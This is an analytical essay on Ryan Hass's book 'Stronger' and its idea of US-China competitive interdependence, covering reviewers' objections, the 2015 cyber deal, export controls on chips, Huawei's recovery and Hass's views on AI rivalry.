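# Ryan Hass's "Stronger" and competitive interdependence in US-China technology rivalry

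## The book, its author and the meaning of competitive interdependence

Yale University Press published Ryan Hass's *Stronger: Adapting America's China Strategy in an Age of Competitive Interdependence* on March 9, 2021. Hass, a former American diplomat, uses "competitive interdependence" to describe a relationship in which two powers compete in most fields while still affecting and relying on each other. He argues that the United States and China will remain rivals, that neither can end its reliance on the other, and that Washington will gain more by improving its own condition than by obstructing China.

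### The author and the book

Hass worked on China policy in government before he wrote the book. According to his curriculum vitae (Hass, 2025), he joined the State Department in 2001, worked on Korean and Taiwanese affairs, spent two years learning Mandarin, and served in the political section of the embassy in Beijing from 2009 to 2012. From 2013 to 2017 he was director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia on the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. In that role he advised President Barack Obama and joined his delegation to Beijing for the 2014 state visit, according to his Brookings staff profile, *Ryan Hass*. He joined the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington, in 2017 and has run its John L. Thornton China Center since July 2023. He also advises McLarty Associates and the Scowcroft Group, consulting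 firms whose clients do business abroad. This work is relevant to his argument because he counts American sales in China among the ties that bind the two countries.

Hass credits diplomacy with making him less ideological. In an interview with the Asia Experts Forum, he said diplomats learn to expect absolute victory only at the end of terrible wars. He said Americans will not turn China into the country they wish it were, so they have to rank their objectives and ask what tools they have to reach them. Years of meetings also left him skeptical that Beijing follows a master plan. In *Ryan Hass on His New Book “Stronger”*, an interview for the Carter Center, he told Kathryn Putz that Chinese officials are “feeling their way forward” much as Americans are.

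Hass divides the book's 229 pages into seven chapters. The first two are “America's enduring strengths” and “China's strategic ambitions”, and the third is about competitive interdependence. The fourth, “Technology competition”, is the only one whose title names a single field of policy. The last three are “Mitigating risks of conflict”, “Navigating great power relations” and “Moving forward”.

### The debate in March 2021

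The book came out seven weeks into Joe Biden's presidency. By then, Washington had largely given up engagement, the older policy of drawing China closer through trade and regular contact. Nye (2020) recounts in *Power and Interdependence with China* that Donald Trump's 2017 national security strategy named China a strategic and economic rival. Hass holds that the Biden team agreed with this assessment but changed the policy response. An article from NDU Press (2021), the publisher of the Pentagon's National Defense University, supports his view.

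The right prescription was an open question. Containment means blocking a rival's growth in power and influence, as the United States tried to do with the Soviet Union. That precedent fits China badly. RealClearWorld's *Dropping the Cold War Framework in U.S.-China Competition* (2024) points out that the American and Soviet blocs hardly traded. The two governments could therefore compete over armies and spheres of influence with little risk to their own companies. Containment also requires partners, and in the spring of 2021 Hass saw no friend of the United States willing to join a bloc against China.

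Decoupling is the deliberate cutting of trade, investment, research and supply links between two economies. Vice President Mike Pence rejected it in 2019, but Nye reports that many observers thought the Trump administration's tariffs on Chinese goods had already begun it. Hass told the Asia Experts Forum that under Biden, advocates of "full-scale economic decoupling" no longer held senior posts, which implies that some had before. The term "full-scale" leaves room for narrower restrictions. In *The "new normal" in US-China relations*, an August 2021 Brookings essay, Hass quotes Nye's view that America can keep a security risk such as the Chinese company Huawei out of its telecommunications network, but that ending all trade with China would cost too much.

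Export controls are a narrower tool. They are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods and technology to foreign buyers or require a license for it. Officials can use them to keep a few military items from a rival, or they can expand the list until they are in effect containing a whole industry. Supporting some export controls therefore does not show which strategy a person favors.

Chinese leaders were also reconsidering the relationship. Writing during the pandemic, the historian Julian Gewirtz described how China under Xi Jinping had been reassessing interdependence for years. He found members of the Chinese elite urging the leadership to use the crisis to reset the terms of interdependence in China's favor. He complained that Americans debating decoupling paid far too little attention to Chinese thinking.

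On March 19, ten days after the book's release, senior Biden officials were in Anchorage, Alaska, for their first face-to-face talks with their Chinese counterparts. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Yang Jiechi, a senior Chinese diplomat, led their delegations in trading rebukes in front of the press. The Chinese side later called the American approach condescending, and the Americans accused the Chinese of grandstanding. Hass discussed the scene at his book launch on March 23 (transcribed in Brookings' *Stronger*, 2021). He called it a sign of “the new normal”, but noted that once the reporters had left, the delegations worked through serious issues for more than eight hours. He thought the meeting showed both parts of his idea, an open rivalry and common concerns, including Iran, Afghanistan and world markets, that force the two governments to deal with each other. The evidence for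 the second part was thin. Kylie Atwood of CNN, one of the launch's moderators, noted that the Americans had promised no concrete results and had come away with none.

### Why Hass expects both rivalry and dependence to last

Hass expects the competition to continue for reasons that a change of US president would not remove. He told Putz that the two countries have different systems of government and different economic systems, and that both see themselves as leaders in Asia and the world. Their interests also collide over Taiwan, Hong Kong, human rights and the treatment of people in Xinjiang. He told the Asia Experts Forum that they also disagree in principle over whether individual liberty or social stability should come first.

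On the other side, he puts commerce first, though his figures vary. He told Putz that two-way trade was $700 billion a year, and some months later he told the Asia Experts Forum that it was more than $600 billion. He didn't name the year or say whether he was counting services as well as goods in either interview. He also told Putz that American firms sell over $400 billion in products inside China. Trade statistics exclude much of that, because products that American companies both make and sell in China don't cross a border.

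His August 2021 essay gives a fuller account. China was America's largest partner for trade in goods in 2020, and exports to China supported an estimated 1.2 million American jobs in 2019. He cited an estimate by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that investors in the two countries held as much as $3.3 trillion of each other's stocks and bonds at the end of 2020. Scientific collaboration between the two countries grew by more than 10 percent a year on average from 2015 to 2019. Over 370,000 Chinese students attended American colleges and universities in 2019–20, about a third of all international students there. Hass acknowledged one tie that had withered, Chinese investment in the United States, which both governments had restricted.

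The two countries also face dangers that neither can keep out by itself, such as pandemics, climate change and global recession. A government can reduce its trade with a rival if it accepts the consequences, but it cannot opt out of what Nye, in the passage Hass quotes, calls “the ecological interdependence that obeys the laws of biology and physics”.

Hass concludes from this that neither government can impose its will on the other without unacceptable losses or risks, and that neither can do the other much harm without hurting itself. Interdependence, he told Putz, "should bound competition" and keep it short of "runaway hostility". The "should" is part forecast and part advice, because mutual dependence gives leaders a good reason for restraint but they may still ignore it.

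Interdependence can also give each country leverage over the other. *Symbiosis and Strife*, a study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, like Hass, expects the ties to persist, and compares the two countries to conjoined twins whose circulatory systems no surgeon could separate. But it also describes how ties built in better times come to look like vulnerabilities once relations sour, because a supplier may gain leverage by threatening to withhold what it supplies. Scholars use the term weaponized interdependence for coercing another country by exploiting its dependence on one's goods or networks. Hass's argument holds only if the fear of mutual damage outweighs the temptation to do this.

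### How the idea sorts issues

Hass described competitive interdependence to the Asia Experts Forum as a “framing device” and warned against treating it as a cure-all. It helps officials recognize what kind of problem they face. For example, he regards the dispute over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, as irreconcilable. No compromise will satisfy both sides, so the task is to live with the disagreement without going to war over it.

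Other disputes leave room for a bargain. Hass gave the forum no example, but the trade deal from Trump's first term fits. Hass told Putz that it was the only negotiated agreement of those four years and that it came out of intensive talks between the American trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, and his counterpart, Liu He.

Infectious disease is one of the issues on which both countries gain or lose together. At the launch, Hass suggested a worldwide surveillance network to detect new viruses before they spread. He thought that America would not want to build one alone, that China would be unable to, and that a purely bilateral project would also be very difficult. He imagined both countries contributing their expertise to a multinational project instead, though he did not predict that this would happen.

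Covid-19 had already given Hass reason to be cautious. He conceded to the Asia Experts Forum that the habit of confrontation had prevailed during the pandemic, to the detriment of both countries, even though many analysts had long assumed that a mortal threat to humanity would bring Washington and Beijing together. A shared interest therefore gives governments a reason to cooperate but does not ensure that they will. Hass's more hopeful precedent is the joint American and Soviet campaign that eradicated smallpox during the Cold War, a good example of rivals working together out of self-interest. But the two economies barely traded, so commercial interdependence cannot have brought them together, and the case for joint work on common dangers would hold even if US-China trade fell steeply.

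Technology is harder to classify. Atwood observed at the launch that the book lists artificial intelligence, climate change, Covid relief and health care among the subjects on which the two governments should hold sustained talks. But Hass wrote in his August essay that both governments were disentangling their supply chains for sensitive technologies for national security reasons.

### Blinken's formula and an older theory

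In a speech on March 3, 2021, covered in PBS's *Blinken says China poses challenge to U.S. foreign policy* (2021), Blinken said the relationship would be competitive where it should be, “collaborative when it can be, and adversarial when it must be”. In the Brookings transcript, Hass responds that he is “uncomfortable with that framing”, which is probably a transcription error for “comfortable”. The transcript contains other such errors, including “George Cannon” for the diplomat George Kennan, and Hass went straight on to call the formula helpful. He said it preserved space for cooperation, acknowledged fundamental disagreements, and brought American language closer to that of European and Japanese allies. That same spring, he told Putz that it was “about right”.

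The two descriptions are compatible. Blinken described how American officials would act from one issue to the next, while Hass describes the conditions under which they work. Hass also claims, as Blinken's formula does not, that the ties between the two countries limit how adversarial the relationship can become.

Putz credited Hass with coining the term "competitive interdependence", and Hass did not dispute this. Others may have used the term before him, and the thinking behind it is certainly older. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye described an ideal type called complex interdependence, in which many channels besides official diplomacy connect two societies, military security does not automatically outrank other issues, and the governments do not use force against each other. The United States and China plainly meet the first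 condition but cannot be assumed to meet the last, because a war over Taiwan remains possible. Hass's term describes a relationship that has the dense connections of complex interdependence but lacks its assurance of peace.

Keohane and Nye also distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. A country is sensitive if a change abroad hurts it before it can adjust its policies, and vulnerable if the harm continues after it has adjusted. Large trade totals like those Hass cited in 2021 are mainly evidence of sensitivity. Judging vulnerability requires knowing how quickly each side could find or build substitutes for what the other sells it.

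In January 2026, in Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump*, Hass listed what each country could not easily replace. America relies on China for rare earth minerals and magnets, batteries and the active ingredients of medicines. China relies on America for advanced technology and software, aircraft engines, ethane for its chemical industry and high-end machinery. A leader who restricted any of these supplies would invite retaliation, and both countries would lose.

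So far, this is Hass's 2021 argument with better examples. But in 2026 he thought both governments would most likely keep relations calm to buy time, and use that time to “race to escape their vulnerabilities”. He had told Putz that interdependence would be “inescapable”; in 2026 he applied the same word to “near-term conditions”. Complete separation still looks remote. The show notes for *Uneasy Calm* (Kuo, 2026), a podcast interview with Hass, compare decoupling to taking the egg whites out of a scrambled egg. *US-China cooperative interdependence*, a Peterson Institute briefing edited by Marcus Noland, finds that trade has shrunk and fragmented but that both countries still rely on each other in critical supply chains. However, even a partial separation could upset the balance if one country managed it well before the other. Hass expects that whichever government sheds its dependence faster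 will have “a freer hand”.

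## The case for building American strength, and how reviewers answered it

Hass called his book *Stronger* because he thinks the United States is the stronger of the two powers. He also thinks that China's own problems limit what it can do, and that treating it as an enemy would do America more harm than good. If he is right on all three points, Washington can safely put most of its effort into strengthening the United States. The Sinica podcast summed up the advice as “running faster instead of trying to trip the other guy”. A reviewer in *Foreign Policy* disputed all three points. Law & Liberty's *Can America Tame the Dragon?*, a mostly favorable review, raises some of the same doubts.

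### America as the stronger power

Hass (2021) summarized the argument in *China Is Not Ten Feet Tall*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay published the same month as the book. The American economy was then $7 trillion larger than China's. The United States could feed itself and meet its own energy needs, and its population was aging more slowly. Hass also lists the world's best universities, the main reserve currency and a predictable legal system among American strengths. At the Brookings launch he added geography, with oceans on two sides and friendly countries on the others, but he stressed allies most. He said the United States has allies all over the world, while China has only North Korea, “with an asterisk”.

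The economic gap has since widened. The International Monetary Fund's estimates of October 2025 put American output for that year at about $30.6 trillion and China's at about $19.4 trillion, a difference of roughly $11 trillion. This supports Hass less than it appears to, because China's economy grew faster than America's over those years after adjusting for inflation. The dollar gap widened because American prices rose quickly while Chinese prices barely moved and the yuan lost value.

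Adjusting for what money buys in each country reverses the ranking. Claremont Review of Books' *If China Ran the World*, a review of a book by Rush Doshi, cites his calculation that China's economy was already 25 percent larger than America's on this measure. On the IMF's figures, that lead has grown to about a third. Market exchange rates better measure what a country can buy abroad, such as foreign machinery or influence through loans, while adjusted figures better measure what it can pay for at home, including soldiers and ships. Hass's $7 trillion figure was accurate, but it is a better guide to financial weight in the world than to a military contest in Asia.

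Another of his statistics holds up better. At the launch, he said that America's share of world output had stayed roughly constant for more than 20 years and that China had gained its share at the expense of Japan and Europe.

Hass also appeals to history. By his count, Americans had feared national decline six times in 70 years, and the country emerged stronger from the first five. *Know Your Rival, Know Yourself*, a later *Foreign Affairs* essay, describes some of these episodes: the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Soviet expansion in the 1960s and the fear of Japanese industry in the 1980s. The five recoveries are encouraging, but the earlier rivals were easier to compete with than China. The Soviet economy was never close to America's in size, and Japan was an ally with about half the American population. Hass called the book “a bet on the proposition” that America would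 recover again.

The *Foreign Policy* reviewer answered in the spring of 2021, less than three months after a mob stormed the Capitol, that American politics was breaking down. Hass thought the political system had come through the previous four years “pretty much intact”. He relies on its ability to correct itself, because voters can remove a government, courts can overrule it, and a free press makes failures hard to hide. China's leaders have weaker means of discovering their mistakes, and in his view that difference outweighs the messiness of American public life.

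Yet when Putz asked Hass for America's weakest link, he named hyper-partisanship. Tribal politics makes it hard to get anything done, he said, and a country that cannot solve its own problems loses influence abroad. The two answers are in tension because self-correction depends on the elections and legislatures that partisanship disrupts. An election can replace a president without producing a Congress able to pass a research budget. Hass would still take America's problems over China's “any day of the week”, but that comparison doesn't show whether Washington can carry out the repairs he recommends.

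The Law & Liberty reviewer approaches the same weakness from the right. Hass wants America to advertise its founding principles, and the reviewer agrees but doubts that enough of the political class still believes in them. The reviewer blames identity politics, along with universities and other cultural institutions that have long treated those principles as relative. Even if that diagnosis is wrong, a country deeply divided over its own history will struggle to present a single account of it to others.

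### China's limits and American red lines

Hass's list of Chinese weaknesses begins with the economy. According to his essay, China's debt rose from 141 percent of its annual output in 2008 to over 300 percent in 2019. South Korea and Taiwan invested heavily to move from cheap manufacturing into more valuable products, and debt makes it harder for China to do the same. China had also already collected most of the productivity gains from moving farmers into cities and teaching them to use modern equipment, and it was running out of useful things to build.

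China's aging population makes all of this worse. China had about eight workers for each retiree in 2021 and will have two by 2050. Law & Liberty cites the book's estimate that the working-age population will shrink by 170 million over 30 years. Pensions and health care will then compete with research and defense for money. Hass told Putz that Chinese households save heavily because the state offers them so little protection, which leaves them less to spend on the goods Chinese factories make.

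Hass thinks Xi has made China's political system more rigid by concentrating power in himself. Local officials experiment less and wait for instructions. They also hesitate to send bad news upward, which Hass thinks probably slowed the first response to Covid-19 in Wuhan. China has 14 neighbors, four of them with nuclear weapons, and unresolved territorial disputes with five. It buys about half its oil from the Middle East, and its navy could not protect the route in wartime. Hass also warns that self-reliance, China's policy of replacing foreign technology with its own, would cut Chinese firms off from the world's technology market and leave them less able to compete in it.

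The *Foreign Policy* reviewer did not need to dispute any of this. The objection was that Hass never shows how such limits would stop China from crossing American red lines. Hass gave Putz a list of those lines. America would have “real problems”, he said, if China tried to:

- limit American diplomatic, military or economic access to Asia;
- limit American access to other vital regions;
- challenge the credibility of American security commitments to Taiwan or to allies and partners;
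- act aggressively to undermine the international system built up over recent decades.

The objection is a good one, partly because debt and aging weaken a country over decades, while a government can order a blockade in a day. Hass also expects China to have trouble projecting force far from home, but Taiwan is about a hundred miles from its coast. Doshi's evidence, as Claremont Review of Books summarizes it, suggests that Chinese planners are concentrating on the waters near China. They build submarines chiefly to attack American warships, especially aircraft carriers, and give less attention to escorting ships across distant oceans.

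Weakness may even make China more dangerous. The Law & Liberty reviewer takes from the book that Xi's assertiveness partly masks China's vulnerabilities, and adds that adventures abroad can distract a population from trouble at home. Hass also sees some of this danger. He told Putz that as growth becomes less certain, Chinese leaders rely more on nationalism, which pushes them to assert sovereignty forcefully.

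The dispute over Scarborough Shoal, a ring of reefs in the South China Sea that China and the Philippines both claim, illustrates the problem. In 2012, ships from the two countries faced each other there for weeks, and American diplomats believed they had arranged for both sides to leave. The Philippine ships left, but China kept control of the shoal and denied having made a deal. Because the Philippines is a treaty ally of the United States, the episode involved the third item on Hass's list. China's debt and demography did not prevent it. In 2016, when American officials feared that China would build an artificial island on the shoal, President Obama reportedly warned Xi against it, and China did not build one. The specific warning may have deterred China when its general weaknesses had not, though Beijing never explained its restraint.

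Hass's recommendation to Putz, "clarity and consistency", fits that second episode. But the fourth red line is unclear, because the two governments disagree about which Chinese actions undermine the international system and which merely change it. Hass conceded that he had found no easy answer. China's limits are a good reason to doubt that it will overtake America on every front. But they are not enough to deter it at a particular reef or strait, and the reviewer has the stronger argument on this point.

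### What hostility would cost

James Schlesinger, an American defense secretary during the Cold War, warned of "ten-foot-tall syndrome", the habit of seeing Soviet leaders as giants of strength and intellect. Hass thinks Americans now make this mistake about China. In the essay, he says that looking only at China's strengths makes people anxious and then insecure, which leads governments to overreact in ways that damage their own country. Chinese state media encourage this one-sided view by advertising China's successes and America's failures.

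Hass's main example is the Trump administration's tariffs, which were meant to force China to change its trading practices and mostly failed. China retaliated, American farmers needed a $28 billion bailout, and the trade war eliminated an estimated 245,000 American jobs. The tariffs show that a measure aimed at China can hurt the United States, but not that every such measure will. A tariff on ordinary goods is a poor guide to the effects of restricting a technology that China cannot make.

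Hass told Putz that full hostility would do much more harm. Defense spending would rise sharply and crowd out other priorities. Anti-Asian racism, already alarming during the pandemic, would probably get worse. At the launch he cited the treatment of Germans and Japanese in earlier conflicts and of Muslims after the attacks of September 11, 2001. American officials would also come to see every Chinese action anywhere as a threat to counter, which would let Beijing choose where the two countries compete.

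Hass said at the Brookings launch that Vietnam has dealt with China for thousands of years and doesn't need American officials to explain the danger. When those officials travel the world warning about China, allies begin to wonder whether Washington knows something worrying about its own position, and may hedge by keeping closer ties with Beijing. At home, Hass argues, an inflated threat gives politicians a way to call their opponents weak. Evan Osnos of *The New Yorker*, who moderated the launch with Atwood, had encountered a more extreme version among people storming the Capitol in January, who told him they were there partly because China had infiltrated the American government.

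The *Foreign Policy* reviewer had two replies: Beijing already regards America as an adversary, and much of Hass's advice amounts to doing nothing.

Hass accepts much of the first objection. China will “get a vote” on how hostile the relationship becomes, he told Putz, but diplomacy “isn't schoolyard politics”, and America need not treat China badly just because China treats America badly. This reply works for the harms that Americans control, such as racism or a badly designed tariff, but less well for defense spending. If China arms against the United States whatever Washington says, America will have to spend much of that money anyway, and restraint saves less than Hass suggests.

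On the charge of passivity, Hass rejects accommodation outright, since he expects that Beijing would answer concessions by testing how far it could go. The Law & Liberty reviewer identifies a more specific gap. Hass writes that America will do better to strengthen itself than to “slow down China”, and the reviewer points out that much depends on what “slow down” means. Washington cannot make China give up its state-led economic model, but it can act against the theft of American companies' designs or restrict Huawei, and either step would slow China down to some degree. Hass supports action against such practices, so his rule cannot forbid every measure that holds China back. The reviewer worries that he underrates how widespread these practices are.

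Hass's defense of talks is less familiar. At the launch, Atwood asked him the hawks' question of why America should work with Beijing on subjects such as artificial intelligence or disaster relief when it could work with Japan and South Korea. He pointed to past results, including cooperation against Ebola and China's return of an American underwater drone it had seized. He also argued that allies cooperate more readily with Washington when doing so doesn't look like joining an anti-China bloc. If talks fail after an honest attempt, he said, “the world will know where the obstruction is”.

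Events that week partly supported his argument about allies. Three days after the Anchorage talks ended, the United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada announced sanctions over Xinjiang. A former Trump official told Atwood that the previous administration had long tried and failed to arrange this. Governments need weeks to prepare joint sanctions, so the quarrel in Anchorage cannot have caused them. But they show that an administration could compete sharply with China, keep talking to it and bring allies along.

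### The domestic program

Hass told Putz that America should cultivate the strengths it alone controls: its dynamism at home, its alliances and its prestige. At home, he recommended returning spending on basic and applied research to historical levels, improving education, widening access to health care and strengthening the social safety net. He also wanted to rebuild agreement that openness, including to foreign talent, gives America an advantage over China. Abroad, he wanted America to work on shared problems through its alliances and to bring countries together again, as it used to. He saw early signs of this in Biden's summit with Australia, India and Japan and in plans for meetings on climate and democracy.

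The charge of doing nothing is weakest here, since few governments could carry out such a program in a decade. A better objection is that most of it would be worth doing even if China didn't exist. Hass would probably agree. In the essay he warns that using the China threat to spur domestic reform is likely to do more harm than good. He therefore can't use the argument that has most often moved Congress to fund science since Sputnik. He needs both parties to support an expensive program on its merits, though by his own account the political system's greatest weakness is that the parties cannot work together.

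The friendly review shows how hard that would be. The reviewer strongly agrees that America must put its own house in order, and lists “out-of-control federal spending” among the things to fix. A reader who wants less federal spending and one who wants more research grants and health coverage can both endorse Hass's slogan and still oppose each other's bills. Whether Hass was right in what he recommended on research and immigration is a separate question from what Washington did about them after 2021.

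The alliances depend on politics too. As Hass wrote in 2021, China “cannot take them away”, but an American president can give them up. In July 2025, Hass contributed to a Brookings discussion, *Does the United States Need a China Rethink*. Another participant said that if Washington had begun to abandon its allies and international institutions, America would be left with its own economic and military power, which it tends to use coercively.

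### The 2015 cyber agreement

Hass and the *Foreign Policy* reviewer interpret a US-China agreement on hacking differently. The agreement tests their dispute better than most episodes because both governments made a definite promise. In September 2015, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The deal did not cover spying for national security. Hass was the White House's China director at the time.

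In June 2016 FireEye, an American security company, reported that break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen steeply. It dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganization of the military and American pressure. In May 2014 the Justice Department had indicted five Chinese officers for hacking, and in the weeks before Xi's visit the administration signaled that it was preparing sanctions. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. American prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers the next month.

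The lull and the way it ended support a position between faith in diplomacy and skepticism about it. China's leaders seem to have changed their behavior for a while when stealing put at risk things they wanted, including access to American business and a successful state visit. That supports Hass's belief that mutual dependence gives Washington leverage and that talks can turn leverage into a commitment. It doesn't support the idea that strength at home is enough, because the pressure came from indictments and threatened sanctions. It also suggests that such a commitment lasts only as long as the pressure behind it. By 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, and Beijing had less goodwill to lose.

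### The wider reception

Law & Liberty praised the book as concise and very readable, and valued its realism most. In *International Affairs*, Lily McElwee recommended it to readers in business, universities and government, saying that Hass had strong connections to Obama-era officials and that Biden's decision-makers were surely aware of his views. “For this reason alone”, she wrote, China watchers would do well to read it. In that sentence, which the publisher uses in its publicity, McElwee recommends the book as a guide to official thinking without judging whether its argument is right.

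Academic journals outside the United States and Britain also reviewed the book. Shaza Arif's review appeared in 2022 in the *Journal of Aerospace & Security Studies*, published in Islamabad, and *Recenzja monografii Ryana Hassa, Stronger* (Bojko, 2024) appeared in a Polish security journal.

The warmest praise came in endorsements, which publishers solicit before a book appears and which carry less weight as criticism. Susan Rice called *Stronger* “essential reading”, and Jon Huntsman called it “indispensable and timely”. Both had worked with Hass. Rice was Obama's national security adviser while Hass served on the National Security Council staff, and Huntsman was ambassador in Beijing for part of Hass's time at the embassy. Osnos, who praised the book's “confidence without hubris”, was a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings China center. James Fallows, a journalist who has written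 a book on Chinese aviation, called *Stronger* hardheaded and practical.

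## What the argument implies for chips, AI and talks on AI risk

The Law & Liberty reviewer's question of what it means to "slow down" China matters most in technology, because there the United States controls things that Chinese companies can't easily get elsewhere. Across his papers and interviews, Hass argues that America should strictly guard a few sensitive technologies but leave the rest open, because American firms draw revenue, talent and research from their ties with China. He thinks America should get ahead by investing at home and staying open to the world. He also argues that denying China technology across the board will push Beijing to build its own faster.

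### Guarding a little and opening the rest

A "small yard, high fence" policy strictly protects a short list of sensitive technologies and leaves everything else open. In their 2019 Brookings paper, *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, Hass and Zach Balin credit the phrase to former defense secretary Robert Gates. They think any country may defend its "economic crown jewels" but warn that imprecise rules would damage American innovation.

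Restricting only sensitive technologies has proved difficult. In a written exchange organized by Hass, Kim and colleagues (2021), the economist David Dollar agreed that separation in sensitive fields served national security, but he called fencing them off while keeping everything else open “very hard in practice”. He thought officials would probably be too cautious and close off too much. The Biden administration's record supports him. According to *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, the administration repeatedly used Gates's metaphor while significantly expanding its restrictions. The boundary is even harder to draw for AI, because the chips that train a model to read X-rays can also train one to pick targets. Restrictions on military AI therefore have to cover a good deal of commercial computing.

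The case for openness rests on how companies pay for research. Joshua Meltzer, another contributor to the 2021 exchange, argued that a smaller world market means fewer sales, less research spending and less innovation. This applies especially to chips, because a company must spend enormous sums on design before it sells any. Hass and Balin add that American and Chinese researchers were writing more papers together, and that investors from both countries were backing the same AI companies.

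Huawei is an awkward case for this argument. *China's Brute Force Economics* (2022) estimates that Huawei received $75 billion in state financial support, and says that this money, a protected home market and stolen designs let it undercut its rivals and suppress innovation throughout its industry. If so, open trade with a subsidized competitor can reduce the innovation that openness is supposed to encourage. Meltzer pointed out that China already blocks Google, Facebook and Twitter, so America cannot keep the digital market open alone. Dollar thought it would be a mistake to respond with similar restrictions, since openness had served America well, “especially the movement of people and information”. His argument is persuasive for students and scientists, but much less so for subsidized network equipment.

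Hass also wants America to get ahead in its own way. Six days after the book's release, he appeared on Dollar's Brookings podcast, in the episode *Anxiety about China's rise will only hinder America's response* (2021). Dollar worried that Americans would copy China and start subsidizing chosen technologies. Hass agreed, saying that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had started in garages without government direction and had grown because capital was available and laws were predictable. That account omits the federal research grant behind the Stanford project that became Google, and the military orders that sustained the early chip industry. The garage example is also little help with chipmaking today, where a single advanced factory can cost more than $10 billion.

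At the Brookings launch of "Stronger", Hass used space as an example of denial. Since 2011, an American law has largely barred NASA from working with China. Hass said that shutting China out would not limit its ambitions in space, and that both countries would duplicate each other's work and progress more slowly. Five weeks later, China launched the first module of its own space station, which it finished in 2022.

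### “Only China will be able to slow China down”

Hass does not mean this line from the book literally, and it is wrong if read that way. In mid-2021 the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss, in *The Cold War is a poor analogy for today’s US-China tensions*, asked him how it fitted with the American sanctions on Huawei. He distinguished between individual industries and the country as a whole. Some industries depend on chokepoint technologies, which few suppliers can make, and whoever controls one can force a Chinese company to change its plans. China as a whole had responded to restrictions by pushing harder for self-reliance. Hass said this could slow China down if it cut the country off from the rest of the world's talent and ingenuity, but “that would be China's choice”.

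Hass's argument has a weakness. If American restrictions drive China toward self-reliance, and self-reliance slows China down, then Beijing's response to the restrictions helps Washington slow China down. A China hawk could accept all of Hass's premises and conclude that broad controls work.

Hass needs a further reason to oppose the chip controls, and he gave one in 2025 in his contribution to Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*. He wrote that the Biden administration's controls had reduced Chinese firms' dependence on American products, and so had given up in advance a threat that could have made aggression against Taiwan more damaging to China. This is a better argument than the one in the book's slogan, because a supplier has leverage only while the other country still needs its products. But while the United States holds the threat in reserve, China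 can buy the chips and its armed forces can use them.

It is harder to establish whether restrictions caused the push for self-reliance. In early 2021, Hass's *How China is Responding to Escalating Strategic Competition with the U.S* described a leadership that no longer based its plans on stable relations with Washington. It had brought forward a "dual circulation" strategy, meant to make the domestic economy less dependent on foreign suppliers, and was spending "eye-popping sums" on chips, AI and other advanced technology. Beijing was also copying American export controls and investment screening. After Trump returned to office and began a new trade war, Hass's *China Projects Confidence in the Face of Trump's Tariff Storm* reported that Beijing saw the trade war as validating its push for self-reliance.

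Hass concedes that China wanted technological independence well before the chip controls of October 2022, but he maintains that the controls increased the scale and speed of the effort. This increase is hard to measure because, by his own account from early 2021, Xi had already endorsed the effort and officials at every level had taken it up. Huawei is a clearer test because the measures against it came earlier and hit one company hard.

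### Huawei since 2019

Huawei sells phones and network equipment and designs its own chips, but it doesn't manufacture them. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, so American companies needed a license to supply it. New Huawei phones lost Google's apps, though the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could still make their processors. In 2020 Washington extended the license requirement to chips that any company in the world made for Huawei with American tools or software. Advanced chip factories cannot run without such tools, so TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September.

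The limits badly damaged Huawei, which had shipped more phones than any other company in the second quarter of 2020. That November it sold Honor, its budget brand, and in 2021 its revenue fell by almost 29 percent. Hass told Weiss that the limits had pushed the company to consider moving away from smartphones and 5G networks toward products that need fewer advanced chips. For a time, Huawei did put more effort into software, cloud services and electronics for cars.

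In August 2023 Huawei returned with the Mate 60 Pro. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, made the phone's processor with a 7-nanometer process that American officials had hoped to keep out of its reach. Huawei's revenue recovered to 862 billion yuan in 2024, close to its 2020 record of 891 billion, and the research firm IDC ranked it first in the Chinese phone market for 2025.

Huawei has also become the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chips. In September 2025 it published a schedule for new generations of its Ascend AI chips through 2028. Each Ascend chip is weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei connects more of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which joins 384 Ascend chips, had more computing power than Nvidia's 72-chip system of the time but used about four times the electricity. In 2024 analysts who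 took apart an Ascend processor found silicon that the Taiwanese company TSMC had made, apparently for another customer. In the written interview *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (Hass and Chan, May 2026), Hass's Brookings colleague Kyle Chan notes that the United States has tried to discourage other countries from relying on Ascend chips by raising the risk of sanctions.

Hass was right that control of a chokepoint could change a company's strategy and that Beijing would respond with self-reliance. But the retreat from phones that he described lasted only about two years. In 2021 he would not predict whether self-reliance would succeed, and at Huawei it has partly succeeded. He also expected it to hold Chinese companies back, and it has, since Huawei would almost certainly have better processors if it could still order them from TSMC. The restrictions slowed Huawei and still do, but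 they did not drive it out of either business.

### The 2019 paper on AI

Hass and Balin wrote during an earlier period of alarm about AI. In 2016 a Google system beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, as more than 280 million people watched, most of them Chinese. The next year China published a plan to become a global leader in AI by 2030. Politicians and commentators in both countries began to talk about an arms race.

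The Brookings paper objects that this phrase hides how far both countries were pulling ahead of everyone else. About half of the world's roughly 4,500 AI companies operated in the United States and a third in China, and the consultancy PwC expected the two countries to capture 70 percent of the $15.7 trillion that AI would add to the world economy by 2030. If each treats every advance by the other as a loss, neither has much reason to learn from the other or to coordinate on common problems. The figures prove less than Hass and Balin suggest, because the United States and the Soviet Union were also far ahead of everyone else in nuclear missiles and were certainly in an arms race. A better reason for caution is their judgment that neither country will be able to dominate the other in peacetime. Hass repeated this judgment in 2025, when he wrote that the two would be "running side-by-side"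 and criticized Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for using talk of a race to seek incentives and exemptions from regulation.

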